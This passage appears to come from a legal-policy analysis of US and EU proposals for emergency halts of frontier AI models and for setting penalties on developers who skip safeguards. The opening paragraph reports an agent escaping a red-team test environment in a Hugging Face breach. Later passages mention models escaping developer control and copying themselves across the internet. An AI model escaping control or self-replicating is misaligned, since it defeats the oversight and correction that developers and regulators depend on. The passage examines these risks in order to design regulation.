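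The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company would have a fairly good reply. Congress could fix this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

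### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no harm had occurred. Under the July text, the suspension could cover everything the company did with the model or only particular users, purposes or forms of access.

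The definition of this threshold is circular. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition would extend the power to any model that poses a material risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably give "imminent" more weight than that, since Congress put it in a section about emergencies. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating whether the risk or the disaster must be imminent.

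The Secretary can first issue a provisional order. He normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if there is no time. The order then expires within 45 days. To continue the halt, he has to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it on new findings. He must also describe any correction that would end the danger, and he must lift the order once the company has met its conditions.

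A provisional order lasts 45 days, which gives the Secretary little time to issue a final one. A company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all of their time, he has five days left to issue a final order. If he decides a week late, the provisional order will have expired. He can't issue a final order without a provisional one in effect, and he can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, so a dangerous model could return to the market because he missed a deadline. A short automatic extension when the government is late would prevent this, though it would also give the government a reason to be late.

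The main problem for the company is the wait for a judge. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, so an official could halt a company's most valuable product for up to 45 days on a preliminary view of the evidence. After that, a federal trial court in Washington would have to hear a challenge as quickly as possible, but it could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

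According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop other agencies, and even the president, from bypassing the procedure. However, the bill is being rewritten, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full new text was still unreleased.

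The most useful change would be to let Commerce order a specific correction before the danger is imminent, a power the July text does not clearly give. Commerce could then require the developer with the 90 percent limit to install its safeguard by a certain date, and seek penalties and a court order if the developer refused.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge in Washington

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington,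 and no other federal agency could suspend it.

Requiring a court order is reasonable, even though Anthropic would be subject to this law and so has an interest in making the government's task difficult. An official who answers to the president might halt a company's model because the company had criticized the administration, or spare a company whose executives were friendly. A judge with life tenure has less to gain from doing either. A federal judge can also issue a temporary order within hours, before hearing from the defendant, if the danger is serious enough.

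The narrow threshold is harder to justify. A state might prove that a model creates an unreasonable risk but be unable to show that the catastrophe is near, and the judge would then have to leave the model running. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage on this scale. This suggests that the government could rarely use the power, though a judge might still have been able to stop the models involved, because the draft concerns future risk.

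A compromise would let the Commerce Department stop a model for 72 hours without a judge's approval but require that approval for anything longer. A company wrongly stopped would lose three days of business rather than 45, and the government could still act at any hour.

### Testing and market restrictions

Senator Mark Warner's outline for a SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing and verification of models and would ban software designed to defeat their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm's summary doesn't mention a power to stop a model that performs poorly in testing. Without that power, a poor result would put pressure on the company and give other enforcers evidence, but the company could keep selling the model.

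The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Developers would therefore have to wait by default, even when nobody suspects a problem with the model.

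It would also reverse federal policy. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary reviews, and its text rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers binding. The EU's courts can review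 the Commission's decisions, but a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend them.

The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it could act against the 90 percent limit while the American officials were still waiting. But the Act sets no deadline for the dialogue, and a company could prolong it for months. A European order would also leave the model available everywhere else.

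| Design | What must be true | Who decides | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk from one of three causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | As fast as the judge acts | A judge decides before the halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Immediate | Reconsideration within 5 days; appeals court |
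| FRONTIER Act, July text | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate in an emergency | Agency hearing first; a court after the final order |
| SAFE AI Act outline | No stop power described | NIST would lead testing | – | – |
| EU AI Act | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No fixed deadline | EU courts |

Both House bills enforce their orders with daily fines. Like the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Lieu wants a vote before then.

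### Released weights and hidden training

No order can recall weights that a company has posted online. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. The Kill Switch Act would reach even less because it covers companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only posted weights might not be subject to it. A judge could still stop the developer from posting improved versions. For open models, though, the decision that matters is whether to release the weights, and a power that begins with an incident comes too late to affect that decision.

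Training is hard to stop because outsiders can't easily see it. A data centre training a forbidden model uses electricity and makes heat much like one answering customers' questions. A company could also rename the model or continue in another country. The FRONTIER Act deals with renaming by covering modified versions and later models that the company trains substantially on the first one's outputs. The Kill Switch Act has better tools for checking compliance. It would require the company to preserve the weights and its operating records, and Homeland Security to verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or similar means. But the actions it lists involve shutting down systems and cutting off their users, and it doesn't mention training.

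A weekly list of large computing jobs, as in the outline order above, would make cheating riskier. Someone at the company would have to falsify the records, and an employee who knew could report a clear breach of a court order instead of arguing about what counts as reasonable.

### When a halt is worth its cost

An imminence requirement can fail because some dangers move too quickly and others never become imminent. An agent could copy itself across the internet in less than the 72 hours a FRONTIER Act verifier would have to report the risk. If the model with the 90 percent limit has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 500 days, no particular day stands out as the time to act, and even once someone is planning an attack, the government may not know about it.

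A halt can also cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the model's $50 billion of expected benefits arrive evenly over those 500 days, at $100 million a day. Stopping the model completely for 45 days would sacrifice up to $4.5 billion. The chance of a $100 billion catastrophe over the same period is about 0.18 percent, so the halt would prevent $180 million of expected harm. Turning off only the model's hacking tools might be much cheaper. If those tools provide 1 percent of the benefits, turning them off for 45 days would cost $45 million, and if that halved the risk, it would prevent $90 million of expected harm.

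A court should also allow for the chance that the government is wrong. In a 1986 case, Judge Richard Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction if *P* × *H*p is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*d. *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*p is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Here it makes sense to count harm to the public in *H*p and harm to the model's users in *H*d. If the state has a 60 percent chance of winning, the narrow order passes this test ($54 million against $18 million) and the complete halt fails it ($108 million against $1.8 billion).

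With these figures, a complete halt is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe during the 45 days is above 3 percent, which is roughly what people seem to mean when they call a danger imminent. But the threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it would do $10 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.03 percent, and a complete halt is worthwhile at the original 0.18 percent. If a statute's test is only how soon or how likely the harm is, the statute will therefore protect least against the worst outcomes.

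The $4.5 billion is probably too high, because customers could switch to a rival's model and some of the benefits would only arrive later. But a sudden shutdown could itself be dangerous for a hospital or power company that has built its systems around the model. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and it lists moving users to an earlier version as one possible measure.

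A company ordered to stop by mistake may have no way to recover its losses. A private plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post a bond to pay the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. Congress could provide compensation for mistaken halts, which would be fairer to developers, but an official who might have to explain a multibillion-dollar payment would also hesitate longer before stopping a dangerous model.

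## Setting the amount of the penalty

When a developer has created a risk but caused no harm, there is no loss to measure, so its penalty can instead be based on the danger it created or the money it saved. These lead to quite different penalties for the developer that skipped the $600 million safeguard. It saved $600 million, but by adding one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, it created an expected harm of $1 billion.

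### Pricing the risk or enforcing a duty

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham noted the basic formula in 1789. If an act causes harm *h* and the state catches a fraction *q* of offenders, the fine should be *h*/*q*, so that offenders pay for the harm on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act does $1,000 of harm and the state catches a quarter of offenders, so the fine should be $4,000.

When an act creates a risk but has not caused harm, the fine is based on the expected harm instead of the actual harm. If skipping a precaution adds a probability *p* of harm *h*, the fine should be *ph*/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the developer is penalized. This treats the fine as a price, which a company may choose to pay instead of taking the precaution.

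A fine that enforces a duty of care only has to make breaking the duty unprofitable. If skipping a precaution saves the company *c* and the chance of being fined is *q*, the fine has to exceed *c*/*q*. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a precaution costing $700 would have prevented the harm. Any fine above $2,800 would persuade a company to take it, so the $4,000 fine is more than enough.

Suppose the state catches half of the developers that skip the $600 million safeguard. The two formulas give:

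- **Price of the risk:** 1 percent × $100 billion ÷ 0.5 = $2 billion
- **Minimum to enforce the duty:** $600 million ÷ 0.5 = $1.2 billion, so the penalty must be slightly higher

Setting the penalty as a price on risk is right if the state wants to charge developers for the risk they create without judging how they should have behaved. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 billion, more than the harm it would prevent. A developer with a 50% chance of a $2 billion fine would skip the safeguard, because it would expect to pay $1 billion on average.

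Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the court has already decided that the company should have bought the safeguard. A penalty of *c*/*q* is then enough to deter the violation, if the state knows *c*, the amount the company saved. If it doesn't, *ph*/*q* is a sensible substitute. A precaution worth taking costs less than the harm it prevents on average, so *ph*/*q* is always higher than *c*/*q*. The state can therefore deter the violation without seeing the company's accounts, though it still has to estimate the risk.

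A developer can gain more by skipping a safeguard than the safeguard would have cost. Suppose the safeguard costs $600 million and the state catches half of the developers that skip it. If skipping it also lets a developer release its model two months early and earn an extra $300 million, the developer gains $900 million, and the penalty has to exceed $1.8 billion. The penalty can be smaller if courts also order every developer that is caught to install the safeguard at full cost. Skipping it then costs an average of half the penalty plus $300 million, so a penalty slightly above $600 million is enough if the developer gains nothing from installing it late.

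Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, also add the state's cost of penalizing the offender to the fine, because the offender causes that cost too. If a case costs the government $20 million, the fine rises from $2 billion to $2.02 billion. The developer's own legal fees don't change the formula, because the developer already pays them.

### Why not the largest possible fine?

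If careful companies never pay the penalty, a legislature might as well make it very large. The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1968 that the state could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. A $20 billion penalty would deter developers from skipping the safeguard if the state caught slightly more than 3 percent of those that did.

A very large penalty makes mistakes in court more harmful, and it can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a less harmful violation over a more harmful one. If the penalty for omitting one safeguard is already as high as the law allows, a developer that has decided to omit one might as well omit five. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter choosing whether to release a small or large amount of a pollutant into a river.

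They also consider enforcement that uncovers several kinds of violation at once. An auditor reading a developer's records might find a missing signature or a missing safeguard. If the auditor is equally likely to notice either, the fine for each should be proportional to its harm. Setting the same maximum fine would be much too harsh for the missing signature, too lenient for the missing safeguard, or both.

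### When the estimates are wrong

If a penalty is set just above the minimum, even a slight overestimate of the chance of detection can make it too small to deter the developer. The table compares penalties of $1.25 billion and $2 billion for a developer that skips the safeguard whenever the average penalty is below $600 million.

| Share of violations the state really catches | Average cost of a $1.25 billion penalty | Average cost of a $2 billion penalty |
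|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $750 million: installs | $1.2 billion: installs |
| 50 percent | $625 million: installs | $1 billion: installs |
| 40 percent | $500 million: skips | $800 million: installs |
| 25 percent | $313 million: skips | $500 million: skips |

The larger penalty works as long as the state catches more than 30 percent of violations. It also allows for some mistakes in court. With the 20 percent error rates from the earlier example, the minimum penalty is *c* divided by 0.6*q*, or $2 billion.

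A price that is too high does more damage than an excessive penalty for carelessness, because careful companies can usually avoid the penalty. If the state really catches 80 percent of violations but believes it catches half, a $2 billion fine costs the developer $1.6 billion on average, so the developer would buy a $1.5 billion safeguard to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. A price that is too low can be worse. If skipping the safeguard really adds three percentage points of risk, a developer facing the same fine would not buy a $2 billion safeguard that would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, even if the state does catch half of violations.

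A regulator could estimate how many violations the state misses by using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose auditors find ten violations in a year, whistleblowers report eight, and four are on both lists. If the two sources are independent, the auditors found half of the violations that whistleblowers reported, so they probably found about half of all violations. That implies 20 violations, of which the state knows about 14, or 70 percent. The true share is probably lower, because a company that hides something well from auditors will often hide it from its staff too.

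### The bases lawmakers have chosen

No American frontier safety law calculates penalties with either formula. Lawmakers have instead set maximums based on things that are easier to count.

| Law or bill | Basis | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Each violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
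| RAISE Act and SB 315, for missing or false disclosure statements | Each day | $1,000, a fixed amount |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Cost of the computing power used in training | 10 percent for the first violation, 30 percent for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Each day | $2 million, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions |

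**A penalty set per violation** grows with the number of rules a company breaks, which may have little to do with how much danger it creates. SB 53 bases the amount on the severity of the violation, but the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) gives no method for measuring severity. Changes to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 also set penalties per violation, at $1 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

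New York's law and Illinois's *Public Act 0538*, the final text of SB 315, allow larger penalties for "subsequent" violations, but neither defines the term. If a state proves ten violations in one lawsuit, it can argue that nine are subsequent and ask for up to $28 million. The developer can reply that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after an earlier judgment, which would limit the total to $10 million. A company might also try to avoid the larger penalties by developing each model in a new subsidiary. Both laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding who is covered, but they don't clearly combine the affiliates' past violations.

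A penalty set as **a share of computing cost** rises with the scale of the model, so it reflects danger better than a flat sum does, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Acheson, Chou and Epstein's *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval* lists SB 1047's percentages, which would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent danger.

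A developer could reduce a penalty based on training cost by understating that cost. Suppose it trains a model on its own chips and values the computing power at $400 million, when renting the same amount would cost $1 billion. The maximum penalty for a first violation would then be $40 million instead of $100 million. To prevent this, legislators amended the bill to use average computing prices instead of the developer's claimed spending, a change the blogger thezvi welcomed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The amendment would not have solved the deeper problem that training gets more efficient. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the cost, its maximum penalty also falls by nine-tenths.

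**A penalty set as a share of turnover** rises with the size of the company, so it is large enough for the company's managers to notice. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million. But two companies can release equally dangerous models and face very different limits. One that earns €400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, could pay up to €12 billion, while one that earns €2 billion could pay up to €60 million.

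The Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If a developer's turnover rises from €20 billion to €60 billion, its maximum fine for that year is €600 million instead of €1.8 billion. A large group might also put its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. The article refers to the turnover of "providers", so the group could argue that its other businesses don't count. EU competition authorities have long treated companies under common control as one business, and the Commission would probably try to do the same here.

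**A daily penalty** suits a company that is defying an order, because the total keeps growing until the company obeys. If the defiance is certain to be detected, the penalty only has to exceed what the company gains each day by continuing. If it might go undetected, the penalty has to exceed that daily gain divided by the probability of detection.

Daily penalties are less suitable for brief dangerous acts. A developer can post a model's weights online in an afternoon, and the danger may last for years. The developer would say the violation lasted one day, while the state would say it continues as long as the weights are available. Companies can also dispute when a violation began, and an enforcer that wants a larger total has a reason to wait before suing.

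Under the U.S. House bill on kill switches, the $20 million rate applies to any violation of the emergency subsection, so a company could face it for failing to preserve a model's weights even if it shut the model down as ordered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and record, and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. A company would owe nothing for a trivial or technical violation that it corrected within 30 days of discovering it. The Secretary could impose the penalties himself after a hearing, so a developer might object that *Jarkesy* entitles it to a jury.

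S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would set a minimum penalty instead of a maximum. A developer that fails to provide required information about an advanced system, or deploys the system anyway, would pay at least $1 million a day. This would prevent a court from imposing a token fine, but a developer that was ten days late with one document would owe at least $10 million.

A share of computing cost probably measures danger better than the other bases, but still poorly. It gives the same maximum whether the developer omitted a $1 million safeguard or a $600 million one, and whether the omission added 0.1 percentage points of risk or 10. Any of these maximums may also be too low to deter a developer. Even if one is high enough, courts would need a way to choose penalties below it.

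### How British judges grade risk

The Sentencing Council's guideline for health and safety offences, which took effect in February 2016, gives judges in England and Wales a method for grading risk when nobody has been hurt.

The judge first grades the company's culpability as low, medium, high or very high. Culpability is very high if the company deliberately broke the law or flagrantly disregarded it. It can be high if the company ignored its employees' concerns or failed to adopt recognized industry standards. The judge then chooses a harm category, from 1 (the most serious) to 4, based on the worst injury the company risked and how likely that injury was.

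| Likelihood of the harm | Death or lifelong dependence on care | Other serious long-term injury | Lesser injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The company's culpability, the harm category and the company's turnover together determine a starting point and a range for the fine. The judge can move the case to a more serious category, or raise the fine within its range, if the company exposed many people to the risk or its offence was a significant cause of actual harm. The judge normally adds any measurable financial benefit from the offence, including money the company saved by not taking precautions, and then checks that the total is proportionate to the company's means.

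Companies have paid substantial fines for risk alone under this system. In February 2016 a court fined ConocoPhillips £3 million for gas releases on a North Sea platform, although the gas never ignited and nobody was injured.

A judge would probably grade the culpability of the developer with the 90 percent limit as high if its managers had ignored a researcher's warning to save money. The developer created a low likelihood of death, which puts the case in category 3, but a judge might move the case to category 2 because so many people were exposed to the risk. For a company with turnover of at least £50 million, the 2016 starting points were £540,000 in category 3 and £1.1 million in category 2. A judge can go above the usual range if the company's turnover is far higher. However, the largest part of this developer's fine would come from the $600 million it saved.

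The grid is too coarse for catastrophes because it puts one death and a million deaths in the same column, and "low" could describe a probability of 1 percent or one in a million. An AI version could use tenfold steps for deaths and probability, such as 50, 500 or 5,000 deaths and 10, 1 or 0.1 percent. Each step up would multiply the penalty by ten. A 1 percent chance of 5,000 deaths would then receive the same penalty as a 10 percent chance of 500 deaths, because both have an expected 50 deaths. This would approximate the price of the risk, and experts whose estimates differed by a factor of two would often still choose the same step.

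### How the Environmental Protection Agency builds a penalty

Under a 1984 policy, EPA staff set a penalty by estimating the company's economic benefit from the violation and adding a "gravity component" for its seriousness. A penalty equal to that benefit would only return the company to where it would have been if it had obeyed, so a company with any chance of escaping detection could still expect to profit by breaking the law. The gravity component is supposed to leave violators worse off than their law-abiding competitors.

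The EPA distinguishes costs a company delayed from costs it avoided when calculating the benefit. A factory that installs a required filter two years late still buys the filter, so its benefit from the delay is roughly what it earned on the money in the meantime. But it completely avoids the expense of running the filter during those two years.

The gravity component can reflect the risk of harm as well as actual harm. Under the EPA's penalty policy for hazardous waste, officials use a grid that combines the potential for harm with how far the company departed from the rules. A leaking drum near a well can get a high score even if nobody has drunk contaminated water. Officials can then raise or lower the amount based on the company's negligence, cooperation and past violations.

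Suppose the state finds out about the developer with the 90 percent limit two years after the model's release. The company has since replaced the model, so it will never buy the safeguard. It earned 10 percent a year on the money it saved. An AI penalty grid sets the penalty at $800 million for a serious potential harm and a substantial departure from what careful developers do.

| Step | Amount |
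|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard the developer never bought | $600 million |
| Two years' return on that money | $126 million |
| Gravity component from the grid | $800 million |
| 20 percent more gravity for ignoring the researcher's warning | $160 million |
| 10 percent less gravity for cooperating | −$80 million |
| **Total** | **$1.606 billion** |

If the developer still had to buy the safeguard for $600 million, its benefit would be only the $126 million return.

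The EPA's method has no separate step for the chance of escaping detection, so the gravity component has to compensate for it. If the benefit is *b* and the probability of detection is *q*, the penalty deters only if gravity exceeds *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The developer's benefit was $726 million, so if the state detects half of violations, gravity must also exceed $726 million. The $880 million that remains after the adjustments is enough. If the state caught only 10 percent of violations, gravity would have to exceed nine times the benefit, or about $6.5 billion, and a grid designed for a high detection rate would set the penalty much too low.

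The EPA uses this policy mainly to settle cases, and judges don't have to follow it. In *Laidlaw*, the trial court set a penalty of $405,800, below the roughly $1.1 million the company had gained. The judge reasoned that the company would also have to pay a large part of the plaintiffs' legal fees. A legislature that wanted penalties to remove the gain every time would have to say so in the statute.

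For an unreasonable-risk law, the EPA's method is probably the better starting point. The court would already have evidence of the safeguard's cost, because it needed that evidence to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The court could then use the British grades to help set the gravity component, which is more subjective.

### How many violations is one careless release?

When the law sets a penalty per violation, the way violations are counted can affect the total more than the amount set for each one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. State consumer law allowed up to $2,500 per violation. The trial judge imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, and the appeals court accepted about 240,000 communications as violations.

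AI laws leave similar room for argument about the number of violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every update, then releases 40 updates without one. Under SB 53, the state could seek $40 million for 40 failures to follow the framework. The developer would say that it made one decision to stop testing and owes at most $1 million. It could also strengthen its position in advance by making a few broad promises in its framework instead of many specific ones.

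A ban on unreasonable risk could leave the size of the penalty uncertain, because a court might count one violation for each release, each day the model was available or each customer who could use it. With 100 million customers, even $10 per customer comes to $1 billion. Counting each release as one violation, with a maximum penalty large enough for a serious case, would make penalties more predictable than counting customers. The legislature could reserve daily penalties for companies that continue after a court or regulator tells them to stop.

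### When a fine is unconstitutionally large

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, but the government sought to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Bajakajian had deprived the government of information and done little other harm.

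In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines also binds the states. The Court has not decided whether the ban protects corporations, but some state courts have assumed or held that it does. California courts consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay.

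If a developer argues that a large penalty is disproportionate because nobody has been hurt, the state's best answer is that the gravity of an offense includes the danger it created as well as the damage it did. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 1993, when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, against an oil company that had caused $19,000 of actual loss. It did so partly because the company's scheme could have caused far more. The Court was applying a different part of the Constitution, but its reasoning about potential harm should also apply to penalties. An enormous fine for filing a form late would be harder to defend, because it is more like Bajakajian's case.

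The detection multiplier is also vulnerable to challenge. A $2 billion penalty is only twice the $1 billion of expected harm that the developer with the 90 percent limit created. If the state caught 5 percent of violations, though, the price formula would set the penalty at $20 billion, and the developer would object that it was paying for the 19 violators the state failed to catch. Courts usually give weight to a legislature's judgment about how much punishment an offence deserves, so a multiplier written into the statute would be easier to defend than one an attorney general proposed at trial. Better detection would help more, since it reduces the penalty the state has to justify.

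When fines accrue daily, a court must decide whether to assess each day's fine or the total. Colorado's highest court considered this in 2019, in the case of a motel owner that owed $841,200 in daily fines for going years without compulsory insurance for its workers. The court held that corporations are protected from excessive fines and that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence. On that approach, a developer that owed $2 billion for defying an emergency shutdown order for 100 days could have the fines struck down only by showing that $20 million was grossly disproportionate for one day of running the model.

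## Whether capped penalties deter developers from risking catastrophe

A cap on penalties does little to weaken deterrence if courts can still make carelessness unprofitable. The developer that skipped the $600 million safeguard had a one-half chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion. The caps per violation in California, New York and Illinois are far lower.

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would instead fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

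The table compares these limits with two that depend on the size of the model or the company. It assumes that leaving out the safeguard counts as one violation under every rule. This favors the state laws, because a developer that follows a weak framework doesn't violate them. The developer spent $2 billion on computing power to train the model and has an annual turnover of $30 billion.

| Rule | Highest penalty | Average cost at one-half detection |
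|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois laws, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), 10 percent of computing cost | $200 million | $100 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), first violation lasting 500 days | $500 million | $250 million |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $900 million | $450 million |

Skipping the safeguard is profitable under all of these rules. The higher daily rate in the New York bill would make it unprofitable, but only once a repeat violation had lasted more than 400 days. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when Illinois's governor signed the state's law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", though he called it a beginning.

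The flat caps are even smaller relative to the leading developers' revenue. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for its unaudited figure. If it is right, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. Under the EU's rule, a company with a turnover of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion. With a one-half chance of detection, the expected fine would be up to $1.05 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs. Once turnover passes $40 billion, the expected fine exceeds the cost of this safeguard if the European Commission is willing to impose the maximum.

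### Can a limited fine deter an unlimited harm?

An AI catastrophe might do trillions of dollars of damage or kill most people alive. No company could pay a penalty proportional to that harm, so fines can seem certain to fail against the worst risks, as damages do.

But a fine for carelessness only has to exceed, on average, what the company saves by being careless, as Polinsky and Shavell showed with their $700 precaution. A penalty slightly above $1.2 billion makes the $600 million safeguard worth buying whether the catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm or end civilization.

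The size of the harm still matters indirectly, because it determines which precautions a careful developer would take. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, a safeguard that removes one percentage point of risk is worth up to $100 billion, twice what this developer owns. A company that can't afford such a safeguard should not release the model, and if it releases the model anyway, it gains the entire profit. If that profit is $20 billion and the chance of detection is one-half, the penalty has to exceed $40 billion, which is most of the developer's assets. So the reply works well when a company can afford the safeguard, but much less well when the only careful choice is not to release the model.

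It also depends on knowing everything that the company gains by being careless, and on the state catching it often enough.

### Why a company might choose to pay

The cost of a safeguard may be the smallest part of what a developer saves by skipping it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could spread, because competition weakens its rivals' reasons to be careful.

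Suppose two developers are racing to release similar models, and the first to release will earn an extra $4 billion. The $600 million safeguard takes time to install. If both install it or both skip it, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one skips it, that developer is sure to win. Skipping therefore raises a developer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever its rival does, which is worth $2 billion. Adding the $600 million saved on the safeguard brings the gain to $2.6 billion, so if the chance of detection is one-half, the penalty has to exceed $5.2 billion to deter skipping. Yet if both developers skip the safeguard, neither is more likely to win than if both had installed it, and the public faces two dangerous models.

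A penalty large enough to deter both developers would cost each only the $600 million for the safeguard, since neither would lose its place in the race. A developer may therefore be willing to obey a strict rule if it trusts the state to enforce it against everyone. If it expects its rival to pay the fine and carry on, it has a reason to do the same. Some executives may also believe that the first company to build a much more capable model will dominate the economy. If they expect to gain trillions of dollars, no fine the company could pay would deter them.

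Low detection causes a similar problem. If the state catches less than 1.2 percent of violations, a fine would have to exceed the developer's entire $50 billion to deter it from skipping the safeguard. The extra $2 billion from the race raises that threshold to 5.2 percent.

A court can also weaken a penalty by treating repeated carelessness as a single violation. Suppose a developer saves $2.4 billion by skipping the safeguard on four models, and its total penalty is capped at $2 billion. If the state has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each omission, it will detect at least one about 94 percent of the time. The expected penalty is still only $1.88 billion, less than the developer saved, and the fourth omission adds little to it.

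Finally, the people who decide to take a risk may not be the ones who pay for it. An executive who gets a $20 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and who owns 0.1 percent of the company, loses about $2 million if the company pays a $2 billion fine. If the chance of detection is one-half, she expects to lose $1 million and gain $20 million. The other shareholders expect to lose about $1 billion to save $600 million, so they have reason to change how she is paid, but they may not learn what she did until the state sues.

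### Small fines at paper mills

Nobody has tested penalties on frontier developers, so the evidence about deterrence comes from industries with more companies and more frequent violations.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common pollutants each month. They committed 423 violations over the period, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely each mill was to break its limits in a given month, based on recent fines against that mill or others in the state, recent inspections, the mill's size and other factors.

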